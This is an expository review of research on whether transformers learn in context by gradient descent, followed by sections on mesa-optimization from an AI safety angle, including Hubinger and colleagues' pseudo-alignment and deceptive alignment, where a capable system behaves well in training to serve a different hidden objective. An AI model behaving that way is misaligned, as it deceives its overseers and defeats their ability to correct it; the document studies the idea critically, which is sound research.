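Random changes are also a weak baseline. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any other. A random change also wouldn't usually improve a model's answers, while fine-tuning and in-context learning both do. Any two methods that make a model more likely to answer "Positive" after a good review might resemble each other more than they resemble random changes. A better baseline would be another method that improves accuracy without gradient descent.

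Dai and colleagues also list four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share. The first is that both perform gradient descent, which only restates the regrouping. The other three are that both use the same examples, process them in the same order, and act on attention keys and values. The experimenters built these three into the comparison by fine-tuning only the key and value matrices, on the examples from the prompt, with one step per example in the prompt's order. These three properties therefore can't count as findings.

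In a last experiment, Dai and colleagues added "momentum" to attention, by analogy with a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. The modified head also adds up recent value vectors, with less weight on older ones. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for their account, but also note that the change makes attention favor recent tokens, which was already known to help language models.

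### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a version with random weights. An untrained model can't learn in context, so whatever similarity it shows can't come from a learned algorithm. They also revised the attention score to compare how attention changes instead of the attention weights themselves, which may be similar simply because both procedures start from the same model.

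| Score | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scores as well as the trained one, so this score is no evidence of learned gradient descent. The results for attention weights are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The trained model scores clearly higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj, so training may have produced some of the similarity in attention weights.

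They also found that part of the original score for attention outputs was an artifact. Dai and colleagues rescaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the output without examples is a vector $z$ of length 1, and two unrelated procedures add random vectors $r$ and $r'$, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, each with squared length 3. Both new outputs have length 2, so after rescaling the changes are $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$. Both changes contain $-z/2$, so their cosine is 1/4. Unrelated changes can score higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

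Deutch and colleagues also object that information flows differently in the two procedures. In a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the loss at the end of the network and therefore on all the layers above it. They designed a variant of gradient descent without this problem, in which each layer predicts the next word and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights, though both scores fell on AGNews. They couldn't rule out irrelevant causes of the increase, such as the variant's larger gradients, and the variant's scores are still far from 1.

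### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue from behavior. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the examples must affect the outputs of both in the same way. Gradient descent on the average loss over all the examples does not depend on their order, but language models can give different answers when the examples in the prompt appear in a different order.

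This rules out an exact match with that form of gradient descent, but not with the form Dai and colleagues used. As Deutch and colleagues reply, the order of the examples matters when gradient descent takes one step per example. Suppose a weight starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and two examples both have the input 1 but different labels, 2 and 4. Taking the label 2 first moves the weight to 1 and then to 2.5. Taking the label 4 first moves it to 2, and the second step leaves it there. One step on the average loss gives 1.5 in either order.

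Shen and colleagues did test methods that depend on order. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a popular variant. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, measured every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order fell during training. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, and order should matter most at that stage.

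In a broader test on four tasks, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next words under in-context learning and fine-tuning. The two methods shared fewer of these words than two in-context runs with differently ordered examples did. But fine-tuning runs with different step sizes or numbers of passes also shared few of them, so in-context learning may still match gradient descent with settings that nobody tried.

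The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% on AGNews and 49% on SST-2 (the SST2 task above), and it took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. In-context learning did better with only a few examples in most of the comparisons. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes the task from the examples and then uses what it already knows. That explanation doesn't apply to regression, where the prompt is the only source of information about $w$. A language model already knows which words express approval, so it may only need a few labeled reviews to identify the task.

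Shen and colleagues also tried to test the small-model claim by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and found similar gaps. But the gradient descent in that claim happens in the forward pass and leaves the value matrix unchanged, so fine-tuning the matrix is a different procedure.

Shen and colleagues' argument from sparsity has a similar weakness. Scaled up to LLaMA, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. But rotating the coordinates of the keys and queries together fills in the zeros without changing any output, so a dense matrix could do the same computation. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", and their experiments don't support a much stronger conclusion.

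### An exact equivalence for softmax attention

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, build on a theorem by Ren and Liu that keeps the softmax. It equates the output of one softmax attention layer for one query token with the prediction of a model $f(x) = W\phi(x)$ after a single gradient step. The function $\phi$ turns a vector into an infinitely long list of features, chosen so that $\phi(a)^\top\phi(b) = e^{a^\top b}$. In one dimension, $\phi(a) = (1, a, a^2/\sqrt2, a^3/\sqrt6, \dots)$, because the products of matching entries then add up to the power series of $e^{ab}$. The exponentials in the softmax become dot products, and the same regrouping as before gives

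$$h = W_0\,\phi(q) + \frac{1}{D}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q)$$

The query's tokens supply the initial weights $W_0$, the examples' tokens supply the gradient step, and $D$ is the softmax denominator.

The theorem holds for any weights, so it gives no more information about what training produced than the linear version does. It also uses "gradient step" in a looser sense. Li and colleagues call $D$ a constant, but their formula for it contains the query. Each query therefore gets its own initial weights and its own step, whereas a model that had learned from the examples would apply the same weights to every query.

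Li and colleagues then swap the two roles, so that the examples supply the initial weights and the query's tokens supply the gradient. The output is the same, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The equation therefore doesn't determine whether the examples supply the gradient or the initial weights.

The equation also doesn't determine which loss the step reduces. The theorem uses a linear loss like the one above. After the swap, Li and colleagues derive the examples' term as one gradient step from zero on the squared difference between $W\phi(k_i)$ and $v_i$, and interpret it as knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The two losses give the same first step, apart from its size, and would differ only at a second step, which the layer doesn't compute.

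### Nearest neighbors and logistic regression

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compare language models with two simple classifiers. The first, a nearest-neighbor classifier, takes a vote among the labels of the most similar examples. The second, logistic regression, fits a linear boundary between the labels and represents gradient descent here. For each test question, they retrieved up to 30 similar examples and gave them to both classifiers and to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

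They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. The language models agreed with both classifiers on some tasks, and on average slightly more with nearest neighbors. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples:

| Task | Nearest-neighbor accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Kappa between them |
|---|---|---|---|
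| AG News | 88% | 89% | 0.87 |
| News Category | 82% | 87% | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 72% | 92% | 0.44 |
| Implicit Prompts | 78% | 78% | 0.33 |
| SemEval-2019 | 46% | 70% | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | 59% | 58% | 0.09 |

On AuTexTification, a test of detecting machine-written text, the accuracies are almost equal but the answers barely agree. On AG News, accuracy alone explains much of the agreement. If two classifiers were right 88% and 89% of the time on four equally common topics and made independent errors, their kappa would be about 0.7.

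Narnoli and Surdeanu found more agreement on tasks where the retrieved examples were more relevant to the question. With 20 examples, the correlation was 0.80 when a person judged the relevance. It covers only six tasks, so it would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. They suggest that when the examples are less relevant, the language model relies on what it learned in training, which would explain its large advantage on SST-2.

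A language model's resemblance to both classifiers doesn't show which mechanism it uses, because the classifiers also resemble each other. If nine of the ten retrieved articles are about sports, a vote gives "Sports", logistic regression probably does too, and so will a language model that ignores the examples and recognizes the topic. Resembling logistic regression isn't specific evidence for gradient descent, since Newton's method can fit the same boundary.

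The two descriptions are compatible. A softmax attention layer averages values according to how similar their keys are to the query, which is a weighted nearest-neighbor vote if the values hold labels. The theorem that Li and colleagues use implies that the same layer also takes a gradient step.

Prompts on which the classifiers disagree would be more informative. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the labels A, B and A, and the query is 2. The nearest neighbor gives B, while logistic regression gives A because a linear boundary can't separate 2 from both 1 and 3. If a language model answered B, that would be evidence against logistic regression on these inputs. It wouldn't be evidence against gradient descent, which can also produce B when used to fit a classifier with a squared input term.

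## From matching gradient descent to containing an optimizer

The claim that transformers run gradient descent drew attention in AI safety because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm. If a network ran it, training would have produced an optimizer that no one programmed. Safety researchers had already described how such a network could go wrong.

### What makes a system an optimizer

The standard definitions come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer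 because it doesn't search for anything itself, although its designer did.

The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so matching outputs isn't enough to satisfy it. Behavior alone fits too many objectives. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we can always write down an objective that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, and even a bottle cap scores perfectly on an objective of this kind.

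Training a network is an optimization process, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. Its objective is the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (after a Greek word for "below"), and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which results from training.

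The two objectives can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that plans routes to doors and an agent that plans routes to red things will behave identically in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will plan efficient routes to the wrong places. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, and it is dangerous because it still plans well but pursues a goal nobody intended. In an extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment, a capable system with a different objective would behave well in training because doing so serves its own objective.

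In 2019, Hubinger et al. had no trained example of a mesa-optimizer, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could see little of what happens inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer.

### Why training might favor an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks favor mesa-optimizers, and they illustrate this with a simple model. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It costs $f(x)$ of those bits to produce a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own on each task. Training spreads the rest over $N$ tasks that each need a different policy, so the total for each task is

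$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If the budget is large enough, this is highest where $f'(x)=N$. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, so doubling the number of tasks doubles the amount of optimization the network should do itself.

In-context regression with a fresh weight vector in every prompt is an extreme case of task diversity. The results of Raventós and colleagues fit the model's prediction, since their transformers memorized the training tasks when there were few and approached ridge regression when there were tens of thousands. But the model covers only how far the network narrows down the possibilities, not how. A closed-form solution narrows down the weights as far as a long run of gradient descent does. Task diversity is therefore a reason to expect a network to work out its answer from the prompt, but not to expect it to do so by search.

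Hubinger and colleagues also expected limits on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because such limits push the base optimizer to work out good rules in advance. The fixed number of layers in a forward pass is one such limit.

### The debate over the 2022 result

Von Oswald and colleagues posted *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* in December 2022. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, led to an argument about what the result meant. The summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes the user davidad, who called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

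Another commenter objected that minimizing squared error on a few examples is not a goal about the world. Much of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that choose actions by their real-world consequences, because such systems may have reason to gain power or resources whatever their goals. A network has no such reason when it fits a line to some points.

The reply was that the 2019 definition doesn't mention power-seeking. If it did, ordinary neural network training wouldn't count as optimization either, since it only adjusts weights to reduce a loss. The objector agreed that the transformers might be optimizers, but said that most functions are safe to optimize. Both sides are right, because a system can meet the definition without seeking power or being dangerous.

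A later comment considered how the result could support the argument about deceptive alignment. A network that had learned an internal optimization algorithm would be a counterexample to the claim that training is unlikely to find one because it would be inefficient to learn. A skeptic could still say that training has no reason to favor optimizers with goals about the world over optimizers that only fit data. The commenter predicted that someone would find the more worrying kind, with goals about the world, in Decision Transformers, which learn to choose actions from records of earlier actions and rewards, but knew of no case yet.

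### A gradient without an objective

The user nostalgebraist denied that the transformers were optimizers even in the harmless sense. A program that can compute the derivative of any function it is given differs from one that computes a single fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of some function. According to nostalgebraist, the transformers in the paper are of the second kind. They follow the gradient of the squared error, but they contain nothing that could compute the gradient of a different loss. The summary quotes nostalgebraist's objection that calling such a program an optimizer is vacuous, since any program maximizes some function.

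The arithmetic of a linear attention layer supports this description. If $e_i = y_i - wx_i$ is the remaining error on example $i$, a gradient step on the squared error changes $w$ in proportion to $\sum_i e_i x_i$, and a step on the absolute error changes it in proportion to $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(e_i)\,x_i$. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the label slots hold the errors and the layer multiplies them by the inputs. The layer matches a gradient step on the squared error only because it doesn't alter $e_i$ before multiplying, and it never computes the squared error itself. Someone could build a network that replaces each error with its sign, but that network would have a different fixed formula.

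The objection is too strict as a general test for optimization. A ten-line program that fits a straight line by repeated gradient steps also contains only the fixed formula, and it is an optimization algorithm by any textbook definition. But the objection is correct under the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The safety argument also depends on this requirement. In the maze, the worry is that the agent's planning could stay the same while its target changed from doors to red things. A network with no separate target can still make mistakes on new inputs, but it can't make them by planning well for the wrong objective.

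### How much retargeting is enough

The summary's author found it plausible that an optimizer should be retargetable, meaning that one can point the same search at a different objective, but asked what this would require in practice. Would a transformer count if different prompts made it minimize the absolute error, the squared error or the largest single error? Would it count if someone could switch between these by changing one internal parameter? How much of the circuit could they change before it became a new circuit? Nobody in the thread had an answer, and the author suggested that there might be no clear cutoff.

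The three losses are easy to tell apart on the right prompt. If three examples all have the input 1 and their labels are 1, 1 and 10, a weight of 1 minimizes the absolute error, 4 minimizes the squared error, and 5.5 minimizes the maximum error. If an experimenter could switch a network's prediction among these three numbers by changing an internal value, and the same change had the corresponding effects on many other prompts, that would be strong evidence that the value was a setting for the network's objective.

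Almost anything can meet a weaker standard. With inputs 1 and 2, changing the labels from 3 and 6 to −3 and −6 moves the minimum of the squared error from 3 to −3. A gradient descent layer follows this change, but so does the OLS formula, which involves no search. Even a test that changes one parameter can be too easy to pass. Reversing the sign of the step size makes the layer increase the loss instead of reducing it. With the original labels and a step size of −0.2, the weight estimate goes from 0 to −1.5 and then to −3.75, moving away from the solution. This is a new objective, but it's the only new one that changing the step size can produce.

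### Building the objective from the sequence

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a training setup closer to that of language models. They trained their networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, without arranging the sequences into inputs and labels. A workshop abstract under the same title, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, most clearly defines mesa-optimization as a learned process in the forward pass that first constructs an internal learning objective and then solves it by optimization.

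This definition is looser than the one from 2019, since it doesn't require the network to represent the objective explicitly. It also leaves unclear how much search "optimization" involves. The group later proposed a "mesa-layer" that computes the least squares solution by updating a matrix inverse. They describe this layer as solving an optimization problem, but it doesn't compare or improve candidate solutions for a given set of data.

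In the simplest experiments, each sequence came from the rule $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$ plus noise, with a new random $W$ for every sequence. A network can estimate $W$ by least squares if it treats each state as an input and the following state as its label. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the first attention layer prepares for this. It attends to the current and the previous state, and a linear probe could recover the previous state from its output almost perfectly. In their account, this pairing defines the mesa-objective

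$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

and later layers reduce it. The evidence about those later layers is uneven:

- A single linear attention layer with ready-made pairs again came very close to one gradient step.
- In a six-layer linear network, 16 numbers per head could stand in for 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the group found the resulting formula hard to interpret as mesa-optimization and couldn't match it exactly to their construction.
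- In full transformers with softmax attention, probes for the next state and for the preconditioned input became more accurate from layer to layer. Probes can't show that the network uses what they recover.
- The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell with sequence length almost exactly as they do for three and seven steps of the construction. The group tuned those steps for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer. The match for three layers is the more telling one, because a three-layer network is further from the best possible prediction.

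They also replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the states had enough dimensions, this barely raised the loss from the second layer onwards. That counts against the theory that these layers look up the most similar earlier state, because such a lookup needs a sharply nonlinear softmax. The result doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the other methods that linear attention can carry out.

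nostalgebraist had remarked that if real transformers work out their objective from the context, the 2022 result can't explain how. The 2023 networks go only part of the way, because the first layer's attention pattern was the same whatever the sequence contained. The numbers in the objective come from the prompt, but training fixed the rule for pairing them, and the use of squared error is as hard-coded as before.

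### Fitting the wrong pairs

Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained transformers regression prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, which the networks had never trained on. The transformers' errors fell as the number of examples grew, but they did worse than ordinary regression. The researchers traced this to the networks' fixed rule of pairing every two neighbors, which also treats $y_1$ as an input with $x_2$ as its label, though the two are unrelated.

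If the true weight is 1 and the prompt is 2, 2, −1, −1, the correct pairs are 2 with 2 and −1 with −1, which give a weight of 1. Adding the false pair, 2 with −1, lowers the least squares estimate to 3/9, or one third. More examples don't correct this error. In these experiments the labels vary as much as the inputs, so the false pairs double the total variance of what the network treats as inputs. On average they add nothing to the covariance between those inputs and their labels, so the estimate approaches half the correct weights.

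This resembles the maze with blue doors on a very small scale. Pairing every two neighbors was right for every training sequence and is wrong here, yet the network still uses the extra data to improve its fit. Least squares on the same false pairs produces a similar error curve, including a brief rise in error at the start that also occurs in language models. The failure is good evidence about which data the network fits, but little evidence about whether it searches for the fit. It also involves no goal about the world.

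Von Oswald has put limits on the claim. In the 2022 thread, he agreed that his group had explained the inner workings only of transformers made entirely of attention layers, and said he tried to claim this only for the simple problems they had studied. In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023), he said that the group didn't really study language models and resorted to linear probes for deeper networks. He called the probe result on his slide "cherry picked".

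### The chain from matching outputs to a safety problem

The argument from a regression experiment to a worry about language models requires six claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The last column shows whether each claim holds for a single linear attention layer that computes one exact gradient step.

| Claim | Evidence needed | One exact gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs match an optimization algorithm's | Agreement on prompts where rival methods differ | Yes |
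| The steps match | Internal states that respond to changes as the algorithm's variables would | Yes, but there is only one step |
| The network represents an objective | Something inside it that redirects the same procedure to a different objective | Only through the examples, since the form of the loss is fixed |
| The network searches by that objective | Successive candidates that improve on it, also in unfamiliar cases | Doubtful, since it makes one fixed move |
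| The objective can differ from the training objective | Skilled pursuit of something else on new inputs | Only in which data it fits |
| The same is true of large language models | The same tests on a pretrained model | No |

The claim about search is the hardest to judge. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as a search through possible weights, so there would be a good case for saying that a network searches if it moved through many successively better estimates. But plain gradient descent with a fixed step size never checks whether an estimate is better than the last. With inputs 2 and 4, labels 6 and 12 and a step size of 0.2, the estimate starts at 0 and alternates between 0 and 6 forever. The loss is the same at both values, and the solution, 3, is halfway between them.

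A procedure that computed the loss could detect that the first step hadn't reduced it and try again with half the step size, which would give exactly 3. One could test a network for this on inputs much larger than those in training. If it adjusted its steps because the loss had failed to fall, it would be using its objective to guide a search. The transformers that Hill and colleagues trained at a single input scale failed on rescaled inputs, so they show no sign of such a check.

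### Optimizers that don't use gradient descent

A transformer that doesn't run gradient descent may still contain an optimizer. Fu and colleagues argue that transformers improve their predictions at a rate similar to Newton's method, which, like gradient descent, minimizes squared error through successive estimates. If they are right, the network runs a different optimization algorithm, and the questions about its objective remain open.

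An optimizer needn't use derivatives. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of possible futures as it estimates the value of its actions. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar. Such a network would fail every test for gradient descent, but it would be closer to what worries them than any regression network because it would be choosing among actions.

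A network could also find the minimum of a loss without being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. If it computed the OLS formula directly, it would fit the examples better than any finite run of gradient descent, without searching. It is unclear whether that would make it safer. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

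### MesaNet, where the algorithm is known

Researchers had to infer which algorithm the networks discussed so far were running, but in *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm into the network. Their language models keep the general layout of a transformer but replace each attention layer with an improved mesa-layer, which solves a least squares problem at every token. Each head turns the tokens into keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, as in ordinary attention. It then uses the matrix $\Phi$ that best predicts all the values so far from their keys, with a penalty on large entries.

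Two other recent designs, linear attention and DeltaNet, also amount to fitting such a matrix but take only one gradient step per token. The table compares the three designs in one dimension after two tokens. Both tokens have the key 1, and their values are 3 and 5. The table leaves out the penalty and the mechanism for gradually forgetting old tokens.

| Layer | Update at each token | $\Phi$ after both tokens |
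|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, step size 1 | One gradient step on $-v\,\Phi k$ for the newest token | 8 |
| DeltaNet, step size 0.5 | One gradient step on the squared error for the newest token | 3.25 |
| Mesa-layer | Exact minimum of the squared error over all tokens | 4 |

The mesa-layer stores two running totals, $G=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and $H=\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$. For a query $q$ and a penalty matrix $\Lambda$, its output is

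$$G\,(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q$$

The layer uses conjugate gradient to look for a vector $z$ with $(H+\Lambda)z=q$, which avoids inverting $H+\Lambda$, and then multiplies $z$ by $G$. At inference, the solver can stop as soon as the remaining error is small enough, so harder sequences get more steps. With no steps, $z$ is $q$ and the layer becomes a form of linear attention.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters. At each size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better on average than an ordinary transformer and several recurrent models with the same base architecture. But it was worse than transformers at recalling details from earlier in the text.

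MesaNet satisfies the early claims in the chain by design. There is also a stronger case that it represents an objective than that a gradient step does, because its stored totals determine the loss of every possible $\Phi$, up to a constant. In the example, $H=2$ and $G=8$, so the loss is $\Phi^2-8\Phi$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $\Phi=4$. Unlike a fixed gradient step, the solver also measures how far it is from a solution and continues until it is close enough.

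But these layers don't make MesaNet a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, because programmers wrote the optimization algorithm. In this arrangement, which Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, the learned part of the system supplies only the objective. They suggested that it might ease some of the problems with mesa-optimizers. In MesaNet, training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each layer fits to what. Knowing the solver doesn't reveal what those vectors represent in a model with a billion parameters. The objective also isn't a goal about the world, since each head only fits some vectors in the current sequence to others.

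MesaNet's accuracy is also weak evidence that ordinary transformers solve least squares problems internally. The 2023 paper argued that if they do, adding a layer that solves these problems directly should improve them, and that this was one way to check the hypothesis. But such a layer might help even more if transformers couldn't already solve these problems, so an improvement is consistent with both cases.

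### The step to large language models

Even a complete account of regression networks would not settle the last claim in the chain, because language models may use the examples in a prompt mainly to recognize the task, as Shen and colleagues suggest. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post from the later debate, points out that a regression prompt makes the task clear, but "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by "Berlin" in a quiz or by another question in a list. To choose between these continuations by gradient descent, a language model would first have to turn the text into a mathematical problem with a loss to minimize. The post's author had hoped to learn how, but the 2022 paper doesn't address it.

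Language models can also search in a way that the regression experiments leave out, by writing out several plans, comparing them and choosing one, with the text they have already written serving as memory. Hubinger and colleagues expected that being able to store intermediate results would favor mesa-optimization, because it gives a system more time to compute than a single pass would. A language model that chose its actions this way could meet their definition of an optimizer even if no forward pass contained anything like gradient descent.
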